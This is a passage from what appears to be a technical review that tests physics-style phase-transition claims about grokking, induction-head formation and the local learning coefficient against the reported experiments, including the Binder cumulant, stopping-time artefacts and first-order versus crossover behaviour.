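The quantity Φ is therefore a well-supported order parameter for what a settled network has learned. The transition has proper control parameters, a broken symmetry and a large-system limit, and Φ is not a measure of test performance. This evidence does not establish that the transition causes the delay. A first-order transition can trap a network in its old state, but the theory does not calculate how long the network would stay there.

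### The modulus as system size

Zhao objected that grokking experiments have no built-in large-system limit. Bi and colleagues propose to supply one by increasing the modulus p, which is the order of the group, while keeping the transformer and its training method fixed. They use only prime values of p so that the tasks all have the same structure. The control parameter is f, the fraction of the p² possible pairs that are in the training set.

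Their order parameter is the spectral head-tail contrast. They feed pairs that were not used for training into the network and record the activity of its second-to-last layer, which is 128 numbers for each pair. The covariance matrix of these numbers has 128 eigenvalues, each of which gives the variance along one direction. If v_j is the share of the total variance in the jth largest eigenvalue, the contrast is

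m = ln[ (v₁ + … + v₅) / (v₆ + … + v₁₂₈) ].

The contrast is 0 if the first five directions account for half of the variance, 4.6 if they account for 99%, and −3.2 if all 128 directions have equal shares. A network that represents numbers with a few Fourier waves should have a high contrast. Unlike the Fourier measures of Nanda and colleagues, it can be calculated without knowing which waves to look for.

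The main sweep for addition covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten values of f from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,500 runs. A second sweep covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 values of f between 0.36 and 0.46. In the main sweep, the contrast went from low to high as f increased, and it rose more steeply for larger primes.

### The Binder cumulant and the chain of tests

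To check whether this steepening indicates a transition, Bi and colleagues use a standard tool of finite-size scaling, the Binder cumulant

U₄ = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²).

In a magnet, the angle brackets are averages over the fluctuating states of the system. In the disordered phase of a large magnet, m has a Gaussian distribution around zero, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩², so U₄ = 0. In the ordered phase, m is close to either +m₀ or −m₀, so ⟨m⁴⟩ = ⟨m²⟩² and U₄ = 2/3. At a continuous transition, the U₄ curves for different system sizes cross near the critical point. *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) uses these crossings to locate a critical point.

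The cumulant can also help identify the kind of transition. According to *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), it has a minimum near a first-order transition, where the distribution of the order parameter has two peaks, but not near a second-order transition. The absence of a common crossing may indicate a crossover.

Bi and colleagues take their averages over the 50 seeds. They apply the tests in order, so that the claim of a transition could fail at any stage:

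| Test | 13 primes, 53–251 | 6 primes, 149–397 |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction where the curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Evidence that the susceptibility peak keeps growing (ΔAIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U₄, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |
| Two separate groups of runs | – | not found |

The susceptibility in the third test is the variance of m across seeds, multiplied by 50. AIC scores how well a curve fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Here it compares a power law, which grows without limit, with A(1 − e^(−Bp)), which levels off, as the susceptibility would at a crossover. Both curves have two parameters, and a positive AIC difference favors the power law.

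Bi and colleagues conclude that the change is a transition rather than a smooth crossover, but that its order is unresolved. A strongly negative minimum suggests a first-order transition, but they would then expect the runs to divide into two groups, and the runs do not. In the main sweep, subtraction and multiplication gave similar crossings, but at different training fractions.

### How well the magnet's tests carry over

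The contrast has no natural zero in the disordered phase. Bi and colleagues describe it as positive, which must refer to the measured values, since the formula also allows negative ones. This matters for the cumulant. If m has an average μ and a small spread s between seeds, then

U₄ ≈ 2/3 − (4/3)(s/μ)².

If the spread is 10% of the average, the cumulant is 0.653. It is therefore close to 2/3 both when all runs memorize and when all runs generalize, provided the runs give similar values, whereas in a magnet it changes from 0 to 2/3 across the transition.

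The cumulant dips between these two regions, where the runs disagree, so a minimum does not indicate a first-order transition here, although it would in a magnet. Two dips of different widths or at slightly different positions can also cross without a critical point. Bi and colleagues reply that they do not interpret the values 0 and 2/3 literally, and that the crossings remain meaningful if the contrast follows a single finite-size scaling law. But that law also needs testing, and their direct attempts to fit it failed, with different pairs of primes giving values between 0.5 and 3.0 for the exponent that describes how the transition sharpens.

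The depth of the dip is more informative, because U₄ is negative only when ⟨m⁴⟩ is more than three times ⟨m²⟩². For a positive quantity, this requires some runs to have over three times the contrast of others. A few outliers can make U₄ negative. If 45 runs had a contrast of 2 and five had a contrast of 10, U₄ would be −0.83. One of the two checks for separate groups requires groups of balanced size, so five outliers would not count as a second phase. The other, a smoothed histogram, should show a group this distinct but could miss a thin tail.

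The susceptibility has a different problem. For a magnet, physicists multiply the variance of m by the number of spins, which grows with the system. Bi and colleagues multiply the variance of the contrast by the number of seeds, which is 50 at every size. They correctly reply that a constant factor can't affect whether the peak grows, but all the growth then has to come from the variance itself. A magnet's variance can't grow indefinitely because m lies between −1 and 1, whereas the contrast has no such limit and tends to be higher for larger primes. If the gap between memorizing and generalizing networks widens with p, the variance grows even if the boundary between them gets no sharper.

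The only alternative compared with the power law, the curve A(1 − e^(−Bp)), is also easy to reject because it never rises faster than in proportion to p. A peak that grew faster than that across the measured primes would count against the curve, even if the peak leveled off at p = 1,000. Bi and colleagues describe their comparison as a test against one simple alternative, not every possible crossover. Their primes span a factor of 7.5, which leaves little room to test others.

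Bi and colleagues also keep the network's width at 128 as p grows, because changing the width would change the model. They warn that the network's capacity could become the bottleneck at much larger p. A larger magnet has more spins, each with the same surroundings as before, but here the same network has to handle more numbers. The results therefore don't show what would happen if the network grew with the task.

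### A boundary made by the stopping time

The most serious problem is that training stops after 40,000 steps. Bi and colleagues stop a run earlier only if it has grokked, trained for at least 5,000 more steps and reached a stable contrast. This rule keeps them from measuring a generalizing network too soon, but they treat a network that is still memorizing at step 40,000 as settled even if it would have generalized later.

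Power and colleagues found that networks take longer to grok when they have less training data, so a fixed cap on training time is enough to create a threshold in f. Suppose each reduction of f by 0.01 made grokking take 40% longer. Raising the cap tenfold would then move an apparent boundary from f = 0.39 to about 0.32. In the two-weight network, stopping too early also shifted the apparent threshold in weight decay.

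The 40,000-step cap also allows more passes through the training set for small tasks than for large ones. With f = 0.39 and 512 examples per step, the cap allows about 18,700 passes for p = 53 and about 830 for p = 251.

Such a threshold could also sharpen as p grows. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on addition with seven moduli and recorded when each run reached 50% test accuracy. The spread of these times, relative to their average, fell as p^(−0.71), so doubling p reduced it by about 39%. If grokking times in Bi and colleagues' transformers behave similarly, then when p is large, nearly all runs at a given f will grok before the cap or nearly all will miss it. The share of networks that generalize would then change more steeply with f as p grows, even without a transition between settled states.

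Chen and colleagues interpret the narrowing as finite-size scaling near a critical point. They treat the training epoch as an inverse temperature, weight decay as an external field and the sum of squared weights as the order parameter. At their standard setting, all 30 runs reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, so every network goes through the change during training. They point out that the proposed order parameter is nonzero both before and after the change.

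Their strongest evidence is a comparison of critical exponents, the powers that describe how quantities change near a critical point. They arranged the hidden neurons in a line, with strongly interacting neurons close together, and merged neighboring pairs. This is a version of the renormalization group, a method that finds exponents from how a system's interactions change at coarser scales. Five exponents obtained this way agreed with direct measurements to within 10%.

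The agreement is weaker evidence than five separate matches would be, because the predicted exponents all follow from two nearly equal numbers, 0.69 and 0.65. Replacing both with 0.67 gives 0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 1.49 and 2.05, compared with measured values of 0.55, 0.55, 0.48, 1.40 and 2.00. The fits also use different ranges of epochs for different quantities. The variance used as a proxy for the susceptibility peaks at epoch 118, although the assumed critical point is epoch 145.

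### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass and reject a first-order transition. A liquid becomes a glass when it cools too quickly for its molecules to form a crystal. The result is a disordered solid that can take a very long time to approach equilibrium. In their analogy, training loss is the energy. Training lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a memorizing state. The network then slowly relaxes toward a generalizing state.

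They tested this by measuring entropy, here the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy. Their sampling method, Wang-Landau molecular dynamics, moves the weights while penalizing combinations of loss and accuracy it has already visited. Eventually it visits all combinations about equally often, and the accumulated penalties give the entropy. Each entropy map took tens of millions of updates.

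The networks were one-layer transformers trained on half of all pairs for p = 67. On two tasks, x + y and x² + y, ordinary training led to grokking. Training loss fell while test accuracy stayed low, then accuracy rose at low loss, so the path on the entropy map was roughly L-shaped. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy along the second part of this path. At low loss, the generalizing region was much larger than the memorizing one, and the most probable test accuracy varied continuously with the loss. On a third task, x³ + xy² + y, ordinary training did not lead to generalization, and the largest region was not a generalizing one.

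When they fixed the overall size of the weights at a value known to suppress grokking, training followed the equilibrium curve much more closely. They also built an optimizer called WanD from their sampling method. Networks trained with WanD generalized after about 2,000 steps, as they did with the standard optimizer AdamW, but with almost no delay after memorization. The overall size of the weights kept growing during these runs, which is evidence against explaining grokking only by shrinking weights.

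These results make a simple barrier between memorization and generalization less likely in this network, but they don't rule out a first-order transition. A first-order transition can produce a continuous curve at fixed training loss, because fixing the loss is like fixing the energy of water instead of its temperature. Melting is first-order, yet as ice at 0 °C absorbs heat, the melted fraction rises continuously from 0 to 1. In Rubin and colleagues' mixed phase, two kinds of state also coexist while the share of one grows smoothly.

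The entropy map also reduces over 200,000 weights to two numbers, one of which is the test accuracy that needs explaining. Two regions can be adjacent on the map even when the paths between them in weight space are narrow or blocked. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) makes the related criticism that the entropy analysis does not describe the dynamics directly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slow relaxation to weak gradients after memorization, but the maps contain no relaxation times.

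They say their results overturn the earlier conclusion, and suggest that differences in architecture and data probably explain the disagreement. The conditions do differ in important ways. Rubin and colleagues calculate equilibrium with weight decay and noise, in the limit of large networks, while the entropy maps are for small networks whose weights can move freely within fixed bounds. The maps cover only one training fraction, 0.5, so they don't test what happens as the amount of data changes.

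*The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, complicates the claim that grokked networks end up in equilibrium. It compares two networks with 100% test accuracy and the same total weight size, one from AdamW and one from the entropy sampler. When both were trained to memorize 500 random examples while training continued on the original task, test accuracy on that task fell to about 75% in the AdamW network but only to about 95% in the sampled one. Before this extra training, one of the attention matrices had an effective rank of 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the sampled network.

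The comparison used one starting network of each kind, and the AdamW network had trained for only 120 epochs with its weight size fixed to suppress grokking. Still, it shows that networks with the same test accuracy can be in very different states, which is a reason not to use test accuracy as the order parameter, although the entropy study did.

### Avalanches of gradients

Ping Wang proposes another quantity, an effective dimension D(t) of the gradients during training. The gradient contains one number for each weight, the slope of the loss in that weight. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, assigns each of these numbers to a point in a random graph that has nothing to do with the network's own connections. Any number whose size is in the top 10% passes 30% of its value to its neighbors. This can push them over the threshold too, causing an avalanche.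 Wang measures the largest avalanche, s_max, in networks with different numbers of weights N and fits

s_max ∝ N^D.

Random Gaussian gradients give D ≈ 1. In small networks that learn XOR (whether two bits differ), D was 0.90 before the networks learned the task and 1.20 afterward. These values imply that the largest avalanche in the 2,001-weight network, the largest tested, was about 18 times the size of that in the smallest, 81-weight network before learning, and about 47 times afterward. But the training set contains all four possible XOR inputs, so there were no unseen inputs to generalize to. Wang describes the change as an abrupt learning transition, not the usual delayed generalization.

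In a companion paper on ordinary grokking, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) trained transformers of six widths on addition modulo 59. D fell from 1.12 to 0.92, whereas it rose in XOR, so a value above 1 indicates the learned state in XOR but the unlearned state in modular addition. Wang suggests that both systems are attracted to a shared critical state at D = 1, but in both tasks D passes through 1 and moves away, unlike a system near an attractor.

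The crossing also depends on how Wang defines time. Networks of different sizes grok at epochs ranging from 29 to 3,000, so Wang measures time in each run relative to the epoch at which test accuracy exceeds 99%. Without this alignment, the transformers show no clear crossing. The curve that is supposed to explain test accuracy is therefore partly defined using test accuracy.

D stayed above 1 in runs that did not grok, and its values separated from those in grokking runs 100 to 200 epochs before the grokking runs generalized. This is useful evidence that the gradients differ between the two groups, but it is harder to use as a warning because D is not defined for a single run.

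D is hard to treat as an order parameter mainly because it is a slope across network sizes. It has no value at any one size, so nobody can check whether its change gets sharper as networks grow. The measured shifts are also small. In the first paper, the avalanches altered the gradients used for training. When Wang removed this effect as a control, D changed by up to 0.14 for modular addition near the time of grokking. The averages before and after grokking are only 0.12 and 0.08 away from 1.

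### Experiments that would separate the readings

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies examine different conditions. Bi and colleagues vary the amount of data and look for a boundary near f = 0.4. The entropy maps describe networks with f = 0.5, where the generalizing state already dominates. The same network could have a true boundary at f = 0.4 and relax slowly, like a glass, at f = 0.5.

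The first thing to establish is whether the boundary belongs to settled networks or to the stopping time. Two additions to Bi and colleagues' sweep would help:

| Experiment | If there is a boundary between settled states | If the cap on training creates the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Train for ten times as many steps | the threshold approaches a fixed value of f | the threshold keeps moving to smaller f |
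| Start from a generalizing network and reduce f well below the threshold | test accuracy falls | test accuracy stays high |

The ungrokking that Varma and colleagues observed is a version of the second test, and it favors a boundary between settled states. The same test is still needed for a range of moduli, with enough training time to locate the threshold from both sides. At a first-order transition, hysteresis would keep the thresholds measured from the two sides apart for a long time, whereas the gap would close with further training if the transition were continuous.

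A histogram of Fourier strength across the neurons of each network would test Rubin and colleagues' theory. In the mixed phase, specialized and unspecialized neurons coexist in a single network, so the histogram would show two groups of neurons whose Fourier strengths stay apart as the network grows. Bi and colleagues looked for two groups of runs instead. Large networks at the same setting would have nearly the same share of specialized neurons, so their contrasts would form one group.

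Varying the noise in training could show whether grokking is delayed by a barrier or by slow drift through weak gradients. If the network has to climb over a barrier, as in noise-driven escape, the waiting time should depend exponentially on the noise level. If it drifts through weak gradients, the waiting time should depend much less on noise and more on the size of the gradients. If Zhang and colleagues' analogy holds, lowering the training loss more slowly should also shorten or prevent the memorizing stage, just as slow cooling produces a crystal instead of a glass.

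## Induction heads: the loss bump and the attention pattern

Grokking experiments mostly use small networks and artificial tasks, but induction heads form suddenly in ordinary language models, and the change is large enough to show in the loss curve. An attention head is a part of a transformer that assigns weights to other tokens and collects information from them in proportion to those weights. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next.

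### A circuit of two heads

Suppose a text begins "Mira Lopez called. Mira". A transformer with two layers can predict "Lopez" in two steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "Lopez" now also holds the information that the token before it was "Mira".
2. In the second layer, at the final "Mira", the induction head looks for a position whose preceding token was "Mira". It finds "Lopez" and raises the score of "Lopez" as the next token.

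An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this. A head's attention score from one position to another depends only on the information at those two positions, and before the first layer the position of "Lopez" contains no information about "Mira".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and it must raise that token's logit. Using random tokens rules out heads that have only memorized common word pairs.

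In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described testing the circuit in two-layer models by replacing a head's attention with an idealized pattern and measuring how much of the head's contribution to the loss survived. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the first head's contribution. A simple matching rule preserved about 65% of the induction head's contribution, and matching two preceding tokens added another 10%.

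### Curves that change together

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 language models during training, including small models with one to six layers and a separate series with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every ordinary model with more than one layer, three curves changed within the same short period.

| Curve | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | average error over all tokens | falls ever more slowly | falls ever more slowly again, after a brief steeper drop |
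| In-context learning score | loss at the 50th token minus loss at the 500th | under 0.15 nats | about 0.4 nats |
| Prefix-matching score, one per head | share of attention on the token that followed the previous occurrence | low for all heads | high for some heads |

The "bump" is a brief, steeper drop in the loss, and it is the only part of training where the loss curve stops flattening out. The in-context learning score measures how much a longer context helps, and its sign here is the opposite of the paper's formal definition. A score of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

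The main text places the change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. The technical details give 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models.

The loss on individual tokens shows what the models learned. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, it changed in two ways that an induction head would cause. Predictions of the last piece of "Dursleys" improved sharply, because the name had appeared before. Predictions of "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" got worse, because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

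### Moving the bump

One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning. This is what the circuit predicts, but one-layer models differ from deeper ones in other ways too. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the job. Each token has a vector called a key, which other tokens use to decide how much to attend to it. In the "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key k_j of token j with that of the token before it:

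new key = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1).

Here α is a learned parameter of the head, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier. In-context learning also improved at the new transition time.

Removing heads from small models gave the strongest evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning. In those without MLP layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. For the largest models, the evidence is mainly correlational. Olsson and colleagues suggest that these models may instead learn to combine layers in general at the loss bump, and that induction heads are only one of several mechanisms that appear.

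### Which setting changed?

Each of these curves has training time on its horizontal axis. The models also differed in their number of layers, but there is no value between one and two, so varying the layer count can't locate a critical point. The smeared-key design could provide a continuous parameter, σ(α). An experimenter could fix σ(α) at a series of values instead of letting the network learn it, train a one-layer model to the end at each value, and plot the final prefix-matching score.

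Of the three curves, the prefix-matching score is the best candidate for an order parameter because it measures attention on random tokens rather than success at predicting text. The loss doesn't take a distinct value on either side of the bump. The in-context learning score has distinct values before and after the bump, and its later value is about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. But it is a difference between two losses, so it isn't independent of the performance it should explain.

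Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. The network breaks this symmetry when some heads become induction heads and the others don't, much as a soft committee machine does when its units specialize. The highest prefix-matching score in a layer minus the layer's average would measure how far the heads have diverged.

The models span a factor of 1,000 in size, a useful range for finite-size scaling, but Olsson and colleagues saved the large ones too rarely to show whether the change is sharper in larger models. They saved them only each time the number of training steps doubled. For most of them, the saved versions nearest the change come at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion.

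Each model was trained only once, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. In the small models, the learning rate was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the 1–3 billion token window. These details make the bump's exact timing less informative, but they don't undermine its link to induction heads.

### Predicting the onset

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) varied the training settings. Their main model had two layers and 50 million parameters, but they also trained models of up to 350 million parameters and analyzed existing ones of up to 7 billion. They fitted a series of straight lines to the best prefix-matching score and defined the onset as the first bend.

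The number of training updates before the onset followed

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where B is the batch size in sequences and C is the context size, or number of tokens per sequence. Model size made no significant difference. Each update uses BC tokens, so the formula also gives the number of tokens before the onset. The two numbers correlated closely, with r = 0.986 between predicted and observed tokens. The table shows what the formula gives for contexts of 1,024 tokens.

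| Batch size | Updates before onset | Tokens before onset |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,700 | 19 million |
| 16 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 780 | 407 million |

With larger batches, the onset comes after fewer updates but more tokens. If the onset occurred at a fixed amount of data, the last column would be constant. Any such threshold must be at or below 19 million tokens, since small-batch runs form induction heads by then. A run with a batch size of 512 reaches 19 million tokens after about 37 updates but needs about 740 more to reach the onset, so a data threshold could explain only a small part of the wait.

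The formula is less accurate outside the range of the fit. For Olsson and colleagues' small models, which had contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update, it predicts an onset near 0.4 billion tokens, but their window begins at 1 billion. Their slowly rising learning rate may explain some of the difference.

Aoyama and colleagues came closer to drawing a phase diagram when they varied the data. They generated text with chosen values of two quantities. Frequency is how often a token recurs in the context, and reliability is how often the recurrence is followed by the same next token as before. They trained 60 networks, each with a different combination, on contexts of 64 tokens. Induction heads formed only when both values were high enough, with the fitted boundary at

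reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

At a frequency of 0.1, the boundary is at a reliability of about 0.37. At a frequency of 0.9, it is at 0.16.

Frequency and reliability are proper control parameters, because each network trained at fixed values of both and the researchers compared scores at the end. It is less clear that the boundary is a phase transition. The fitted curve is smooth, and at a frequency of 0.1 it climbs from 10% to 90% of its full height as reliability goes from 0.25 to 0.56. All 60 networks were the same size, so the experiment can't show whether the boundary would be sharper in larger ones. Training also stopped at 1 billion tokens, and some networks just below the boundary may only have needed more training.

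The paper explicitly uses "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" interchangeably, and later defines a phase transition as any abrupt change in a behavior or metric. The onset meets that definition, but so does the climb of the two-weight network at a fixed weight decay.

The choice of metric also affects when the change appears. Aoyama and colleagues measured how often the model's top prediction was the token an induction head would predict. This accuracy rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score because it does not count any increase in that token's probability until the token ranks first.

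### A copying task with calculated order parameters

Lavie and colleagues calculated order parameters for part of the circuit, the previous-token head, using a task that isolates its function. The input is a sequence of L random tokens from a vocabulary of V, and the correct output at each position is the token before it. The first position gets the last token, so B D A C becomes C B D A.

The network has one attention layer with one head. Its attention pattern is an L × L matrix G, in which each row lists the weights that one position gives to all the others. No position or token is special in this task, which reduces the possible patterns to a mixture of two:

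G = ĉ₁ · (all-ones matrix)/L + ĉ_G · (copying matrix)/√L.

The copying matrix has a 1 for the previous token and 0 elsewhere. The number ĉ₁ measures uniform attention, or pooling, which reveals how often each token occurs but not where, and ĉ_G measures copying. In the experiments L = 25 and V = 5, so pure pooling with ĉ₁ = 1 gives every token a weight of 0.04. Copying with a weight of 1 requires ĉ_G = 5.

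The control parameter is P, the number of training sequences. For each P, the theory gives the probability of every pair (ĉ₁, ĉ_G) after training with weight decay and noise has reached equilibrium. The probability is proportional to e^(−χLs/2), where χ is a scaling factor that reduces the noise. At the experimental settings, and without terms that don't affect the minimum,

s = 0.69ĉ₁² + 0.28ĉ₁ĉ_G + 24ĉ_G² + 0.04/(1.2p² + 6/P) − (P/37.5)(ĉ_G + 0.2ĉ₁)²/(p² + 0.96ĉ_G² + 150/P),

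with p = ĉ₁ + 0.2ĉ_G.

The first three terms come from weight decay and penalize strong attention. They penalize copying about 35 times as much as pooling of the same size. The other two shrink as the attention pattern fits the data better, and they matter more as P grows. The network settles where s is lowest.

### Linear attention: one transition, then a crossover

The formula above is for linear attention, which uses the attention scores directly as weights, so the weights can be negative. Reversing the signs of both ĉ₁ and ĉ_G leaves s unchanged, because the output weights can also reverse sign and cancel the effect. With little data, the minimum is at ĉ₁ = ĉ_G = 0, where the head contributes nothing.

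Pooling appears first because it is cheap. Setting ĉ_G to zero and ignoring the last term, which is small at this stage, gives a minimum at

ĉ₁² ≈ 5 (1/23 − 1/P) for P above 23.

Near P = 23, ĉ₁ therefore grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold, as in Landau's theory. The network must end up with one sign or the other, so a symmetry breaks, and the transition is second-order.

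Copying can't then have a similar transition of its own, because the only exact symmetry is already broken. The formula contains products of ĉ₁ and ĉ_G, so a nonzero ĉ₁ immediately pushes ĉ_G away from zero, as a weak magnetic field does to the magnetization of a magnet. As P increases further, ĉ_G grows quickly but smoothly, in a crossover. Lavie and colleagues show in a simpler model that without such products, each quantity could reverse its sign separately and there could be two transitions.

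They estimate the crossover at P ≈ 322, where the state with no attention also becomes unstable toward copying. In the trained networks, ĉ₁ began to fall and ĉ_G began to rise once P exceeded about 400.

### Softmax attention: a jump

Standard transformers use softmax attention, which makes all the weights positive and scales each row to add up to 1. Reversing the signs is then impossible. Pooling is also free, because a head with equal scores attends equally to every token. Only one number remains, the weight w on the previous token, which is 1/25, or 4%, under uniform attention. In terms of w, the formula becomes

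s(w) = 0.96 ln²[24w/(1 − w)] − (P/1.5) w² / [1 + (25w − 1)²/24 + 150/P].

The first term is the penalty for departing from uniform attention, and the second is the gain from copying. For a range of P, this curve has two minima. They are equally deep at P ≈ 276, where the lowest point jumps from w ≈ 6% to w ≈ 19%. Like boiling, this is a first-order transition without a broken symmetry, and the order parameter is nonzero on both sides. The new state is far from perfect copying, with w reaching only about 36% at P = 800.

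Lavie and colleagues report the jump near P = 300. The state with little copying remains a local minimum until P ≈ 297, so a network that starts in that state could stay in it until then. The tested values nearest the transition were 250, 275 and 300, so none fell between 276 and 297, where this state is still a local minimum but no longer the lowest one. The experiment therefore confirms a sudden change where predicted but does not test for hysteresis, the clearest sign of a first-order transition.

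The thresholds depend differently on sequence length and vocabulary size. The table uses their formulas with V = 5 and the same noise level throughout. The softmax formula is an approximation for long sequences, so it gives 252 here instead of 276.

| Change | Growth of threshold | L = 25 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, linear attention | V² | 23 | 30 |
| Copying, linear attention | L^(3/2) V^(1/2) | 322 | 85,000 |
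| Copying, softmax attention | L ln²L | 252 | 39,000 |

For long sequences, softmax attention needs much less data to learn copying. At the length used in the experiments, the advantage is small.

### How well the trained networks agree

Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each P with Adam, a standard optimizer, and then continued with Langevin dynamics, the noisy training that Rubin and colleagues also used. The results from both methods closely matched the predicted order parameters. The two patterns accounted for nearly all of the learned attention, except near the crossover in linear attention, where the Langevin runs fluctuated more.

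The Langevin runs are not a fully independent check because they started from the solutions that Adam found. In principle the starting point stops mattering after enough time, but if noise rarely carries a network over a barrier, the runs stay near whichever minimum Adam reached.

With linear attention, the Adam runs fell into two groups, and the researchers kept only the group with the lower loss. Choosing runs by loss, rather than by agreement with the predicted order parameters, is reasonable for a theory about the best minimum. However, the published points show only where the best solution lies and don't describe a typical run. With softmax attention, every run reached the lowest minimum, and the researchers discarded none.

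The paper also gives two different values for the start of pooling, P ≈ 23 from the formula and P ≈ 100 in the description of the experiments. The second value is probably a point where pooling is already obvious, not a measured onset. The tested sizes in this range were 20, 60 and 100, and according to an appendix, attention departs from zero at about 20. The approximate formula for ĉ₁ gives pooling of 0.37 at P = 60 and 0.41 at P = 100, compared with a limit of 0.47. Testing several sizes between 20 and 40 would locate the kink.

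The researchers varied L and V and found the boundaries where the theory predicted. This tests where the transitions occur, but not whether they sharpen as the system grows. The claim that they sharpen comes from the calculation, in which χL multiplies s, while the reported experiments kept χ at 30.

### From the copying task to the loss bump

The copying theory has a clear control parameter, a large-system limit and order parameters that don't depend on the loss. But it isn't a theory of the bump in language model training. In the theory, the amount of data is varied and each network trains until it settles, whereas the bump occurs at one moment in a single run. The amount of data a language model has seen grows during training, but the results of Aoyama and colleagues show that the amount at the onset depends strongly on batch size.

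The missing second layer may matter even more. In the copying task, the previous-token head improves predictions directly. In a language model, much of its value depends on an induction head that reads its output, and the induction head is useless without it. The gain therefore depends on both heads together, just as the output of the two-weight network depends on the product of its weights. That network has a long plateau and then a quick climb, even though no setting changes. Two heads that start weak could produce a bump in the same way, whether or not the copying step has a first-order transition in the amount of data. Lavie and colleagues propose studying a two-layer model next, partly to see whether the kind of transition changes.

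They do see a parallel with the stages observed in training. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* reports on transformers trained to predict random sequences in which each token depends on the one before. The transformers first predicted all tokens with equal probability, then predicted them according to how often each appeared in the context, and finally switched rapidly to using pairs of tokens. This matches the progression from no attention to pooling to copying. The paper also reports evidence that the simpler solutions delay the final one, which would fit either a trap or a slow departure from a saddle.

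The number of stages also depends on the task. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), models learning to infer a task from examples went through several phases, each with its own circuit. Other researchers have used the local learning coefficient to divide transformer training into stages.

### Does a first-order transition come without warning?

Lavie and colleagues argue that growing fluctuations give warning of a second-order transition, but that there is no such signal before the first-order transition in softmax attention. They conclude that the start of copying there is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". In an appendix, they make the weaker claim that the order parameter itself need not show a smooth sign in advance.

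Their formula supports only the weaker claim at the length they tested. The fluctuations grow as the curvature of s at the minimum falls. For L = 25, the curvature at the minimum with little copying falls by a factor of about 4.6 between P = 100 and P = 276, so the variance of w grows by the same factor before the jump. The minimum is already flattening by then because it disappears shortly after the jump. For L = 1,000, the same calculation gives an increase of only about 10% over the whole approach to the transition. The stronger claim is therefore much closer to the truth for long sequences.

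A transition can also be predictable without warning signs. The theory predicts the threshold from sequence length, vocabulary size and noise strength. For language models, Aoyama and colleagues predict the onset from batch size and context size before training begins. If a new run is similar enough to earlier ones, a formula fitted to those runs may predict the transition even when monitoring the model for early signs fails.

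## The local learning coefficient

Most of the quantities so far require some knowledge of what the network learns. The local learning coefficient, written λ, depends only on how the loss varies around a solution. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same function. Researchers often plot λ during training and interpret a jump as a phase transition.

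### The volume of nearly optimal weights

Take a solution w* at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. Their volume V(ε) shrinks as ε falls. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give the general form for small ε:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is often 1. The coefficient λ is the exponent that determines how fast the volume shrinks. Two losses with a single weight w illustrate the definition, where the volume is just the length of an interval.

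| Loss | Length at ε = 0.01 | Length at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² (a bowl) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ (a flatter valley) | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |

When ε falls by a factor of 100, the interval in the bowl shrinks by a factor of 100^(1/2) = 10, while the interval in the flatter valley shrinks by a factor of 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2.

If the loss is a sum of terms that depend on separate sets of weights, its coefficient is the sum of the terms' coefficients. A quadratic bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A network can therefore have many weights and a low λ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that, in this theory, a simpler solution is one with a smaller coefficient rather than fewer parameters.

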